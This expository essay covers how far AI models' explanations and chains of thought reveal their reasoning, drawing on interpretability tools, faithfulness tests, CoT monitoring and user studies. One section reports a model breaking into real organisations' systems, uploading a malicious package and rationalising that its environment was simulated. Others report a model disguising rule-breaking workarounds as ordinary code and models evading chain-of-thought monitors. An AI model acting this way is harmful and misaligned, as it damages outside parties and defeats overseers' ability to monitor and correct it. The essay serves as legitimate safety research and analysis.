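The reconstruction score applies to a whole description, not to each statement in it. Suppose a text is about Korean court records and the description wrongly says that it mentions a particular king. The reconstructor can still use the king's name to identify the subject as Korean history, so R(z) may be close to h. Correcting the mistake might improve the score very little.

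This fits what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found when they checked descriptions against the original texts. Statements about general themes were true more often than statements about names or quotations, and most false statements were at least related to the text. When they deleted statements one at a time, deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the differences were too noisy to show whether any single statement was true.

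Further training raised the reconstruction score, but the rate of false statements stayed roughly the same, so a better score is not evidence that the individual statements are more accurate. The researchers recommend looking for themes and giving more weight to statements that recur over several neighbouring tokens, since these were more often true.

The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which paragraph order or an odd choice of word carries information that no human reader would notice. The researchers tested for this by shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

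All these checks concern statements about the text the model was reading. Anyone with the prompt can see that nobody mentioned a white jacket, but they can't use the prompt to confirm a statement about the model itself, such as that it "suspects a test".

### Reading the activation or guessing

The verbaliser never sees the prompt, so it cannot summarise it directly. But an activation contains much information about the text, and the verbaliser is a capable language model that can draw its own conclusions from that information. Given an activation from a story about an engineer with a secret and a plan to replace an AI, the verbaliser might write that the model suspects a test because the verbaliser itself has inferred that such stories usually are tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this happens less when the verbaliser is given one activation than when it is given the full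 text. They also cannot tell which part of an activation led to a particular statement.

The secret-word game is a cleaner test, because the word never appears in the text. Without the activations, an oracle could be right at most one time in twenty. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. All four beat this rate, so they must get some information from the activations.

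The oracles were still wrong more than half the time when they answered freely, so a user would want to know which answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence, using 6,000 answers for each combination of method and oracle. The table shows the range across the four oracles. "Separation" is the chance that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Calibration error" is the typical gap between the stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers.

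| Source of the confidence score | Correct answers | Separation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 8–13 points |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 6–18 points |
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 4–26 points |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 7–43 points |
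| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 56–78 points |

The confidence score that an oracle writes is the easiest measure of confidence for a lay user to understand, but it is useless. One oracle wrote "100" for almost every answer. Another gave 100% confidence both to a correct answer and to a wrong one about the secret word "blue", whereas measuring agreement among samples gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one.

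Scoring the possible words works best, and it shows that the oracles often had more information than they put into their free answers. Most of the wrong free answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of those cases, the oracle still ranked the right word first when it had to choose from the list. But an auditor looking for an unknown motive has no such list, so Torrielli and colleagues suggest sampling repeated answers instead. Agreement between the answers helps the auditor decide which to check first, but an oracle can repeat the same mistake.

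### Fewer invented names

When an oracle answers a question directly, it is hard to tell whether a mistake came from reading the activation or from answering the question. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) separate the two steps in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. One model tries to rebuild the original text from an activation without seeing any question. A second model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text, which a person can also read.

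To improve the rebuilding, they generate eight versions of each text and score them:

reward = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A

G measures whether a version preserves the gist, D whether it preserves a particular detail, and A how well its names and numbers match those in the original. Training makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring versions than low-scoring ones. This raised the average score for gist and detail from 0.46 to 0.61 on activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.49 for the best competing method.

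The researchers then tried the method on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text that was not in its training data. It invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, while three methods that answer questions directly did so in 87% to 99%. The rate was already 6% before the scoring stage of training, so the scoring did not cause this large reduction. The more likely cause is that the model rebuilds a text without being asked for a name. The method recovered the right name in only 3% of cases, compared with 1% to 9% for the other methods.

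The additional training increased the share of outputs made up largely of repeated phrases from under 1% to 28%. It also reduced accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, which is what the answering model achieved with no text. Zhao and colleagues did not include natural language autoencoders in the comparison, so the results don't show whether the same approach would reduce false statements in Anthropic's descriptions.

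### Explaining a break-in to the public

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The company's first explanation was that the models appeared to have believed the targets were part of a simulation.

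In September, Anthropic revised this explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also disclosed a fourth case. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

The case described as most worrying involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. The model's chain of thought repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated.

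Most of the evidence against taking this at face value came from experiments on the model's behaviour. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were given each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. By contrast, the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly reached that conclusion for about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real far more often, with the share of replays rising from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when the researchers stated outright in the text that the host was on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been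 reckless.

The researchers then used a natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations for 234 actions where the reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of them, or 19%, the description suggested that the environment was real. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout of the payment company Stripe, but according to the description, a real Stripe page had loaded.

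A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

Anthropic rightly describes this evidence as inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive that the model had unspoken doubts. The Stripe page was real, so the verbaliser might have inferred this from details of the page in the activation, even if Mythos 5 had not. "Real" might also have meant only that the page had loaded properly. The 19% has no control figure, so readers cannot tell how often the verbaliser would describe an environment as real when the model had expressed no view.

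The researchers also asked Mythos 5 follow-up questions about whether it was causing harm. In 2,430 answers, it called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. For 103 of these answers (4%), the descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the descriptions may simply have summarised what the model was writing, which was an argument that its surroundings were simulated.

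The company had better evidence for an unnamed research model that was also involved in the incidents. Similar descriptions appeared for 10 of 210 answers in which the model wrote that it would not attack a real target but then carried on with its task. The researchers found no reliable sign of them when the model wrote that the targets were real and stopped. This comparison makes it less likely that the verbaliser mentions rationalisation at random, but the verbaliser may still have been merely summarising a justification in the answer, because only the answers in which the model carried on contained one.

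### Who could check the explanation

Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so readers can check what the model did and whether it described the internet as simulated. The security company can also compare the transcript with its own records of who accessed its database.

Neither can check whether the model had unspoken doubts, because that would require Mythos 5's activations and the autoencoder trained on them. They would then have to run the verbaliser several times on neighbouring tokens, compare the results with those from passages where nothing suggested a real system, and check whether a different method gives similar results. Anthropic has released its training code and autoencoders for several open models, so outside researchers can study how often the technique makes mistakes on those models, but the error rate may be different on Mythos 5.

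METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has more access. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and covers transcripts beyond the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with it. Anthropic did not specify in its announcement whether METR can run the autoencoder itself. If it cannot, it will have to judge the descriptions Anthropic's researchers produced without testing the passages they left out.

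## Testing what models say about their own reasoning

Most people who want to know why a model did something have less access than METR and must rely on the model's own words, either the reasoning it wrote before answering or the explanation it gives when asked. Haiku's claim that it "carried the 1" shows that a fluent account can describe the computation badly. Researchers caught that mismatch with an attribution graph, which takes hours per prompt and requires the model's parameters. Two quicker kinds of experiment use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they can cover thousands of prompts. In one, researchers plant a known influence in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. In the other, they check whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's next answer.

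### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers a four-option exam question about which drug is safest for a patient with kidney disease, and picks B. A researcher asks again in a new conversation, adding "A professor I know thinks it's C," and the model picks C. The added sentence probably changed the answer, since it is the only difference between the two prompts, but the model's reasoning discusses how the kidneys clear each drug and never mentions the professor.

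The design goes back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues used hidden hints in prompts to bias models' reasoning and checked whether the models reported using them. Studies with this design usually take the answers that switched to the hinted option and report the percentage whose reasoning mentions the hint.

Some answers would have switched without the hint, because the random draw can turn a B into a C. Switches to options that the hint did not favour give an estimate of how many. Take 1,000 four-option questions where the model's original answer was not the hinted one. In this invented example, 240 answers switch to the hinted option after the researcher adds the hint, and 80 switch to one of the two remaining options. Chance therefore accounts for about 40 switches per option, which leaves about 200 that the hint caused. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 90 cases, the raw rate is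 90/240, or 37.5%, and the corrected rate is 90/200, or 45%. In general,

corrected rate = m / (s − r/(k − 2))

where m is the number of mentions, s the number of switches to the hinted option, r the number of switches to other options, and k the number of options.

The correction assumes that random switches are equally likely to land on any option and that every mention of the hint comes from an answer the hint changed. It also applies only to the group as a whole, since nobody can tell which 40 answers switched by chance. The researcher also has to decide what counts as a mention. "The professor suggests C, so I'll choose C" clearly counts, while "The professor suggests C, but I'll work it out myself", followed by the answer C, is harder to classify.

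A low rate shows that the reasoning is incomplete, but not that the model meant to hide anything. The test also covers only the influence the researcher planted, so a model that always mentions the professor could still fail to mention that an applicant's surname affected its answer.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) raise another problem: hints sway better models less often and so leave fewer switched answers to examine. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still includes tests that plant hints and other changes, but it leaves out results where fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect.

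### Before the answer and after it

A chain of thought can affect the answer that follows it, but a rationale written afterwards, like Haiku's account of its sum, cannot, so the two can go wrong in different ways. A chain of thought may omit something that influenced the answer, or contain a long argument for an answer the model would have given anyway. When a model writes a rationale afterwards, it may be reconstructing its reasoning from the same facts an outsider would use.

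OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, show why evidence about a model's chain of thought does not carry over to its final answers, or the reverse. On a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", a planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought tended to offer what looked like an independent reason. Astra's chain of thought revealed less about the influence than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even when the two models wrote similar amounts. But Astra's final answers cited the planted change more often than Sol's did, so the two kinds of text support opposite conclusions about whether Astra had become more open about this influence.

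People who want to challenge a decision will often have only a rationale, such as the ones ChatGPT wrote for cancelling humanities grants. Even if chains of thought did very well in tests, these people would not know how far to trust the rationale.

### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues assume that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. In one of their tasks, a model is given a short description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its judgement. The researchers then find a real patient in the same dataset who differs in only one or two recorded features. A second model, the predictor, is given the original case, the first model's answer and the new patient, and predicts what the first model will decide, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then judges the new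 patient, and the researchers check both predictions against that judgement. If the explanation gives age as the deciding factor and only age has changed, the predictor has good reason to expect a different answer.

The measure is called normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%. A value of 100% means the explanation allows perfect prediction, zero means it doesn't help, and a negative value means it makes predictions worse.

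Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and five different models acted as predictors. Every model's explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they gave the predictors the models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

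Earlier researchers created the second case by inserting random words or asking a language model to rewrite the question, which could produce medically inconsistent patients. Other changes tested the wrong thing. In one earlier example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A predictor could interpret the explanation perfectly and still fail, because the explanation gives no information about the weight the model would assign to a dollar bill. Using real neighbouring cases avoids most of these problems, but it restricts the main results to yes-or-no decisions on tidy records. Mayne and colleagues regard extending the method to free text, such as the grant letter, as an open problem.

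The NSG averaged 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations gave no measurable help. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family had more informative explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Randomness accounts for part of the shortfall, since even a perfect explanation cannot make an answer fully predictable if it varies from run to run. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always picked the most likely answer would have reached 77.8%, compared with 35.6% with the explanations.

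All these predictors were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also had people make predictions, both before and after seeing a model's explanation. Mayne and colleagues describe the results, which cover only one domain, as positive.

### Explanations that point the wrong way

Explanations that help on average can still be wrong in a particular case. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and in 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

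In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, this principle still required letting the car continue, but GPT-5.2 made it swerve into the men. It spared the women both times, and its explanation did not reveal this pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

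To find out what produces such failures, the researchers compared cases where a particular feature changed with cases where it stayed the same. When the models predicted whether breast cancer would return, a change in the patient's radiation therapy status made a highly misleading explanation 1.83 times as likely. A change in the tumour's degree of malignancy had little effect, although malignancy influenced the models' answers most. When the models predicted income, changes in education and occupation increased the risk, while changes in race, sex and age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, rather than hiding social bias.

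This is reasonable for the cases tested, but a good score on the prediction test is weak evidence that the model has no bias its explanation leaves out. In Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment, the applicant's stated religion shifted the approval rate by only 3.7 percentage points. An influence that changes so few decisions barely affects a predictor's accuracy, so an explanation could omit it and still score well. An applicant who suspects that her surname counted against her would learn more by submitting the same file many times under different surnames and comparing the decisions.

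### Whether models know themselves

A predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table compares the NSG for the original and replacement explanations, averaged over the top three models in each family.

| Family of the model under test | Its own explanation | Another model's explanation |
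|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were more informative than an outside model's in every family, even when the outside model was stronger. Some of the advantage could come from a model's access to its own reasoning text, but the Gemma models do not write such text and still had an advantage. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves.

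The advantage is consistent but small. Other models' explanations provided about nine tenths of the gain, so any capable model that saw the case and the answer could have supplied most of what the predictors learned. The rest need not come from introspection either, because the same parameters produce both the explanation and the next answer. A model that gives unusual weight to overtime when it predicts who will resign may also tend to mention overtime in its explanations, even if it has no access to its earlier computation.

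A stricter test of introspection requires researchers to know the model's internal state without relying on the model's own report. They can create a state by adding a direction that represents a known concept to the model's activations, then ask the model whether it notices anything. If the model names the concept when nothing in the prompt suggests it, the model cannot have guessed the answer from the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which appeared in October 2025 on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, reports evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. But a model with this ability may not use it when someone asks why it refused a grant.

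Training might make such reports more accurate. Mayne and colleagues cite several studies in which further training made models better at putting internal information into words. They also tested versions of an open model, Olmo 3, saved at different stages of its development. The results suggest that explanations may become more faithful during the later training that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. In other preliminary experiments, explanations tended to help predictors more when the model had stated higher confidence in its answer.

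### When the answer depends on the writing

Following a hint takes very little computation. A model can choose C because the prompt favours it, without writing anything first, so leaving the hint out of its written reasoning doesn't affect the answer. Defenders of the chain of thought reply that hard problems are different, because a model's fixed number of layers limits how many successive steps it can carry out before it produces a token. If a calculation needs more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result, which readers can see, and use it as input for later tokens.

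OpenAI's tests broadly support this. After a model performs a task, a second model, called the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. The question might be whether a hint influenced the answer, or which steps the model took to solve a maths problem that requires certain theorems. Monitors that could read the model's chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and final answer, and they generally did better when the chain of thought was longer.

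However, the argument covers only the steps that a model cannot do without writing them down. A model might write out an applicant's income calculation correctly, because it needs the total, but never mention that her surname tipped a borderline decision towards refusal. Its chain of thought would then be reliable about the arithmetic but not about why she was refused.

Models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks as they improve. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes a test in which Astra had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes. Astra's is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, a level the researchers had not expected until around the end of the decade.

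That estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the existing tests, which were too easy to reveal its limit. The researchers added ten imaginary tests, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This reduced the estimate from about two and a half hours to 19 minutes. A reader objected that the assumption largely determines the result, and the researchers agreed that this is a big limitation. The scores are firmer evidence of a change. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 39% of a set of competition maths problems and Astra solved 77%. On sudoku puzzles, the score rose only from 25% to 31%.

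If an officer needs 15 minutes to assess a simple grant application, a model like Astra might be able to assess it without writing any reasoning. This is only a guess, because the tests consisted mostly of maths, science, puzzles and programming. If it is right, the decisions people most often want explained, which are routine for those who make them, may be among those where a model least needs to write out its reasoning.

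Extra text can also improve a model's answers without explaining them. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, Astra's score on the competition problems rose by about 12 percentage points, presumably because the additional tokens allowed it to do more computation. The numbers contain no reasoning about the problems, so a higher score with more text doesn't show that the text describes what the model is doing.

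### Shorter reasoning in Astra and Mythos 5.2

OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's score is the share of cases with the property in question that a monitor detects, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that always answers "yes" scores zero because it clears nothing.

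Astra's average score across the tests was lower than Sol's at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and because more of its chains were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length, the gap largely closed on three sets of tests but remained on "Patient Opinion" and on a set about destructive actions.

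A reader can see that an empty chain of thought explains nothing. It is more dangerous when a model gives a seemingly independent reason for an answer that a planted change influenced, because that reason looks like a complete explanation. In some programming tasks, Astra also described a rule-breaking workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI considers this consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning but not necessarily evidence of deliberate concealment.

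Some of the differences come from the monitor rather than the text. OpenAI's researchers read the transcripts from one set of tests and found that most of the apparent misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grading model, for example about which file operation needed the user's consent. On average, monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. But this did not make up for the loss, since monitors that saw everything Astra produced generally did worse.

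In its launch announcement, OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps and its greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks. The announcement mentions only tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, but the results above show a decline without such instructions too. OpenAI adds that Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. The company also says that it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

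According to Lindsey, Anthropic has found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought. He cites this and OpenAI's findings as reasons to improve methods that read activations directly.

Training can also make written reasoning less reliable, even on tasks where the model writes plenty of it. If developers reward a model for how its reasoning reads, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing how it reaches its answers. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for doing this by mistake more than once. Redwood warns that a misleading chain of thought might lead people to mistake a model's bad behaviour for an accident. Developers sometimes use one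 model's chains of thought to start training the next, so later models could partly inherit the problem. Redwood does not consider these incidents representative of Anthropic's safety work, because the company's risk report does not currently rely much on reading the chain of thought.

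## How explanations change lay users' judgement

Mayne and colleagues measured whether an explanation helps a reader predict a model's next answer. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually just wants to know whether to believe the answer. Chatbots usually add supporting details to their answers, and a lay user who can't judge an answer directly may judge those details instead. Such an explanation gives reasons to believe the answer, but doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached it.

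The goal is for users to accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. A study has to measure both, because an explanation that led people to accept every answer would seem to work well if the study measured only the right answers.

### Eight questions for an assistant called Theta

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested explanations on 308 adults in the United States. The researchers registered their analysis plan beforehand. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", which the researchers introduced as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. They had actually prepared the responses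 in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time, but nobody told the participants this. They could open the sources but not search the web themselves.

| What Theta showed | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
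|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers sounded more likely. The comparisons between rows matter more. Adding an explanation made people accept both right and wrong answers more often, while adding sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

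Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers. Without sources, average confidence on a seven-point scale rose from 4.55 to 5.26 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong. In both cases, the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from at least 65% to about 28%. Participants rated how well Theta had justified its answer at 5.52 when it was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so the explanations barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

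The sources were real and mostly accurate, which chatbots' sources often aren't, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so the table gives better evidence of the sources' effect, because participants were randomly assigned to see them or not.

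Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. In the Brazil example, Theta answered "yes" and then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People still accepted these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have been easier to doubt anyway.

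### When an explanation helps on balance

Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right answers by 5 percentage points and of wrong answers by 8. If 700 of the model's 1,000 answers are right, people accept 35 more right answers and 24 more wrong ones, a net gain of 11. If only 500 are right, they accept 25 more right answers and 40 more wrong ones, a net loss of 15.

Let p be the share of answers that are right, a the rise in acceptance of right answers and b the rise for wrong ones. The explanation helps on balance when pa is greater than (1 − p)b, or

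p > b / (a + b)

With these invented numbers, the model must be right more than about 62% (8/13) of the time. The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, b is multiplied by three and the threshold rises to about 83% (24/29).

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to an answer without sources raised users' acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. At those rates, explanations improve users' judgement overall if more than 29% of answers are right. When answers already had sources, the rises were 6.5 and 8.7 points, and the threshold was 57%. The difference between these thresholds may be due to chance, because the researchers found no significant evidence that sources changed how explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong answers. Adding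 sources to an answer without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, so it improved judgement whatever the share of right answers.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Theta was much less accurate than the best systems of the time. Under the formula, explanations like Theta's would improve the average result for a model that is right 95% of the time. But a user could be right 95% of the time by accepting everything, and an explanation that makes people more accepting mostly moves them towards doing that. It doesn't help them with the remaining 5%, where their own judgement could improve on the model's output.

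### What the model knows and what the reader believes

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and this often gives some indication of which answers belong to that 5%. Chatbots don't normally show the probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) examined whether readers could infer it from the text.

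The study had 301 participants, recruited in the United States. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both old models, had answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, while a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

The researchers used calibration error and separation, the same two measures as in the tests of activation oracles, to compare these estimates with the model's own probabilities. If readers give a group of answers a 90% chance of being right and only 60% are, the calibration error for that group is 30 points. A separation of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each cell below gives the calibration error in points, then the separation.

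| Model | Model's own probability | Readers, usual explanation | Readers, wording matched to the model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4; 0.75 | 26.4; 0.59 | 15.0; 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4; 0.75 | 29.1; 0.60 | 22.5; 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1; 0.78 | 16.5; 0.59 | 11.1; 0.69 |

The 122 participants who read the usual explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

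The other 179 participants saw explanations that opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", or close variants. Each type came in a long version, a short version, and a version with only the opening statement and no reasons. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words, the typical short one had 34, and the opening statements alone had about nine.

Readers were less confident in an answer when the model sounded unsure, and more confident when the explanation was longer. The Bayes factor for the effect of length was 25 for long explanations over short ones, and more than 100 for short explanations over bare statements. A Bayes factor is how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference, so it measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. Longer explanations did not make readers better at telling right answers from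 wrong ones. Separation was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 moderately favours no difference.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that developers may have caused some of this by training models on human preferences, since people tend to prefer longer explanations.

The last column of the table comes from a simulation. The researchers kept only the cases where the opening phrase happened to match the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. They chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. But for GPT-3.5, separation averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried, which is better than 0.59.

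In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves. Matching the wording to the model's probability helped them judge the model, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps little when the user has no way to find a better one.

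### Can the reader check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a general account of when explanations help. They argue that an explanation improves someone's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer. Their example is a maze. If a model says only that there is a way through, the user must trust it or solve the maze. If the model also draws the path, the user can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. (If it does, the user knows that this path fails, but not that every path does.)

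Most explanations in earlier studies were less useful. A model might classify a hotel review as fake and highlight the words that most influenced the classification. Even if the highlighting is perfectly faithful, the reader still can't tell whether the review is fake. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to checking an answer. In the maze example, a path that reaches the exit is a good answer however the model found it.

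Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the model's answer. In all five tasks where it did, people working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people performed just as well when they saw only the model's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known.

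Theta's sources fit this account because people could use them to check a fact. The contradictory explanations also fit it, because a reader could refute them with simple arithmetic. The longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment gave lay readers more text but little they could check.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking much easier by letting participants open two evidence documents for each claim with a click on the same page. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw neither. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

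Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a far better record than that of Theta's users. The type of explanation made no significant difference. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three never opened any. In the group without explanations, people opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. The explanations apparently replaced some of the checking, but people didn't use significantly more wrong verdicts as a result.

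These results fit Fok and Weld's account, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that the evidence caused the good judgement. "Do more research" is also an easier choice than declaring a verdict wrong. Warren and colleagues added that option after their first testers concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the model.

### Logic questions and visual puzzles

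In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a clear benefit from explanations alone. Eighty people each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on six of the ten.

People who saw only the model's answer accepted 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. When they also saw the model's explanation, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the model's own 60%. With explanations by human experts, it reached only 55.5%. An explanation that raises both figures would improve overall accuracy however often the model was right.

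The same team got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. Among 100 participants, those without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles and those with it solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, but no form of explanation led to significantly better results than the answer alone. In a separate study, 27 people saw the model's answer first and its explanation afterwards. Their accuracy barely changed after they saw the explanation, going from 49.8% to 48.8%, while their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

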